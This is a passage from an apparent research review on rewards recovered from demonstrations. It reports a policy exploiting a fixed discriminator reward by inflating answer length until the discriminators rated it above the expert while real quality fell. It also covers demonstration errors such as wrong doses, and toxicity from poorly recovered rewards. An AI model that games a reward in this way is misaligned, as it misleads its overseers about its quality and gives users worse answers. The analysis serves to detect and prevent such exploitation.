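Because the reward uses a small set of features, we can see how a policy exploits it. In one experiment, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminators once and kept them fixed while training the SFT policy. Both discriminators had positive weights on length and its square. If we ignore products with other features, increasing the length from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the adult discriminator's odds of "expert" by more than ten. The table compares this run with one in which they refitted the discriminators.

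| | Fixed reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, first 50 steps | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Average length, last 50 steps | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| AUC near the end | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

Under the fixed reward, the policy wrote answers longer than the demonstrations' average of 532 tokens, and its win rate ended far below the 79.0% of the SFT model it started from. The discriminators' AUC of 0.076 means that they scored the policy's answers above the expert's about 92% of the time. The policy trained with the refitted reward won 84.2% of direct comparisons.

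The KL penalty, with a strength of β = 0.01, could do little to prevent this. If a response's probability of being the expert's rises from 50% to 55%, its reward rises by 0.095. The optimal policy under this penalty then makes the response about 14,000 times as probable relative to one that stays at 50%. With a penalty this weak, the number of training steps limits the policy more than the reference model does.

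Ye and colleagues saw the same contrast with a neural discriminator, whose weights nobody could read to find the cause. Once a developer has found the exploited feature, removing it may be enough. With length removed, the fixed and refitted rewards gave win rates of 83.7% and 84.6% after SFT. But a policy can still exploit errors in the remaining features, such as the scores from Gemma.

The problem also depended on the starting checkpoint, since the fixed reward caused no comparable growth in length when training began from the original model, so a short trial from one checkpoint doesn't show that a reward is safe to use with another. A direct comparison of the two resulting policies was inconclusive.

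Refitting also makes the reward harder to interpret, because its weights then describe how the expert differs from a policy that keeps changing rather than from one known policy.

### Errors in the demonstrations

Demonstrations can't be assumed to be high quality. In Sun and van der Schaar's harmlessness experiment, GPT-4's demonstrations scored slightly lower than the policy trained on them, even though Sun and van der Schaar say that demonstrations always have higher quality and less noise than preference data. Skalse and colleagues observe that human demonstrations are rarely optimal, and rarely follow the exponential formula that IRL uses to allow for mistakes.

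An expert can be much better than the model overall and still teach it a particular error. Suppose a doctor gives a wrong dose in 5% of answers, while the reference model does so in 1%. With β = 1, the exact reward for a wrong dose is higher than that for a right one by

log(0.05/0.01) − log(0.95/0.99) = 1.65

although 95% of the demonstrations are correct, because the expert makes the error more often than the reference model. SFT would teach the same error rate.

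Restricting the features can prevent this. PARED's discriminators cannot learn to favour a wrong dose unless it affects one of the eight features. But the same restriction stops them from learning to penalise a dangerous answer that looks helpful, harmless and typical in length and topic.

Joselowitz and colleagues recovered rewards from both well-trained and poorly trained experts. In some runs, RLHF had failed to make the model consistently less toxic, and the reward recovered from the smaller of these failed experts classified sentences no better than chance. They then trained new models on both kinds of reward. The table gives the probability of a toxic continuation on prompts designed to provoke one.

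| Model | After SFT | Original RLHF | Reward from a good expert | Reward from a poor expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% ± 0.4 | 6.2% ± 1.0 | 16.5% ± 3.2 |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% ± 1.2 | 22.3% ± 0.6 | 23.6% ± 0.5 |

For the smaller model, training on the reward from the poor expert led to more toxic output than using no reinforcement learning. The larger model changed little under any reward, so its results are less informative. Testing each reward on a few hundred labelled responses before training is an easy precaution, and it would have identified the one that performed at chance.

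### Whether a policy can surpass its expert

Fully optimising the recovered reward with the same β and π_ref used to fit it reproduces the expert's policy, so a developer who wants to move beyond the expert has to optimise the reward more strongly. In the email example, halving β after fitting the reward raises the share of polite replies from the expert's 65% to 93%. The same change raises the rate of wrong doses from the doctor's 5% to 21.5%. Stronger optimisation exaggerates every difference between the expert and the reference model, so it improves the policy only if those differences are mostly improvements and the reward remains accurate for responses more extreme than any demonstration.

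A policy can also do better than an expert whose errors are scattered. Suppose the expert gives the right answer 70% of the time and each of ten wrong answers 3% of the time. A policy that always gives the most common answer is right every time. If instead 60% of the demonstrations share one misconception, the same policy is always wrong. This improvement doesn't require a learned reward, because an SFT policy that always chooses its most probable answer would achieve it.

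The experimental evidence is thin. The small Pythia model trained on the reward from a good expert was slightly less toxic than the original RLHF model (6.2% against 6.7%), but the difference is within the margin of error. Wiliński and colleagues compare their policies with Qwen, Gemma and each other, but not with GPT-5.1's answers. The strongest evidence comes from Sun and van der Schaar, who used their harmlessness reward to select responses that scored higher than GPT-4's demonstrations, but their SFT policy had already outscored the demonstrations without selection.

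The learned reward alone cannot show whether a policy has surpassed its expert, so a developer needs people or a verifier to compare their answers without knowing which is which. PARED's fixed discriminators scored the policy's answers above those of its expert, GPT-5.1, which could have meant that the policy had become better. The lengths of the answers and the separate judge showed that it had not.
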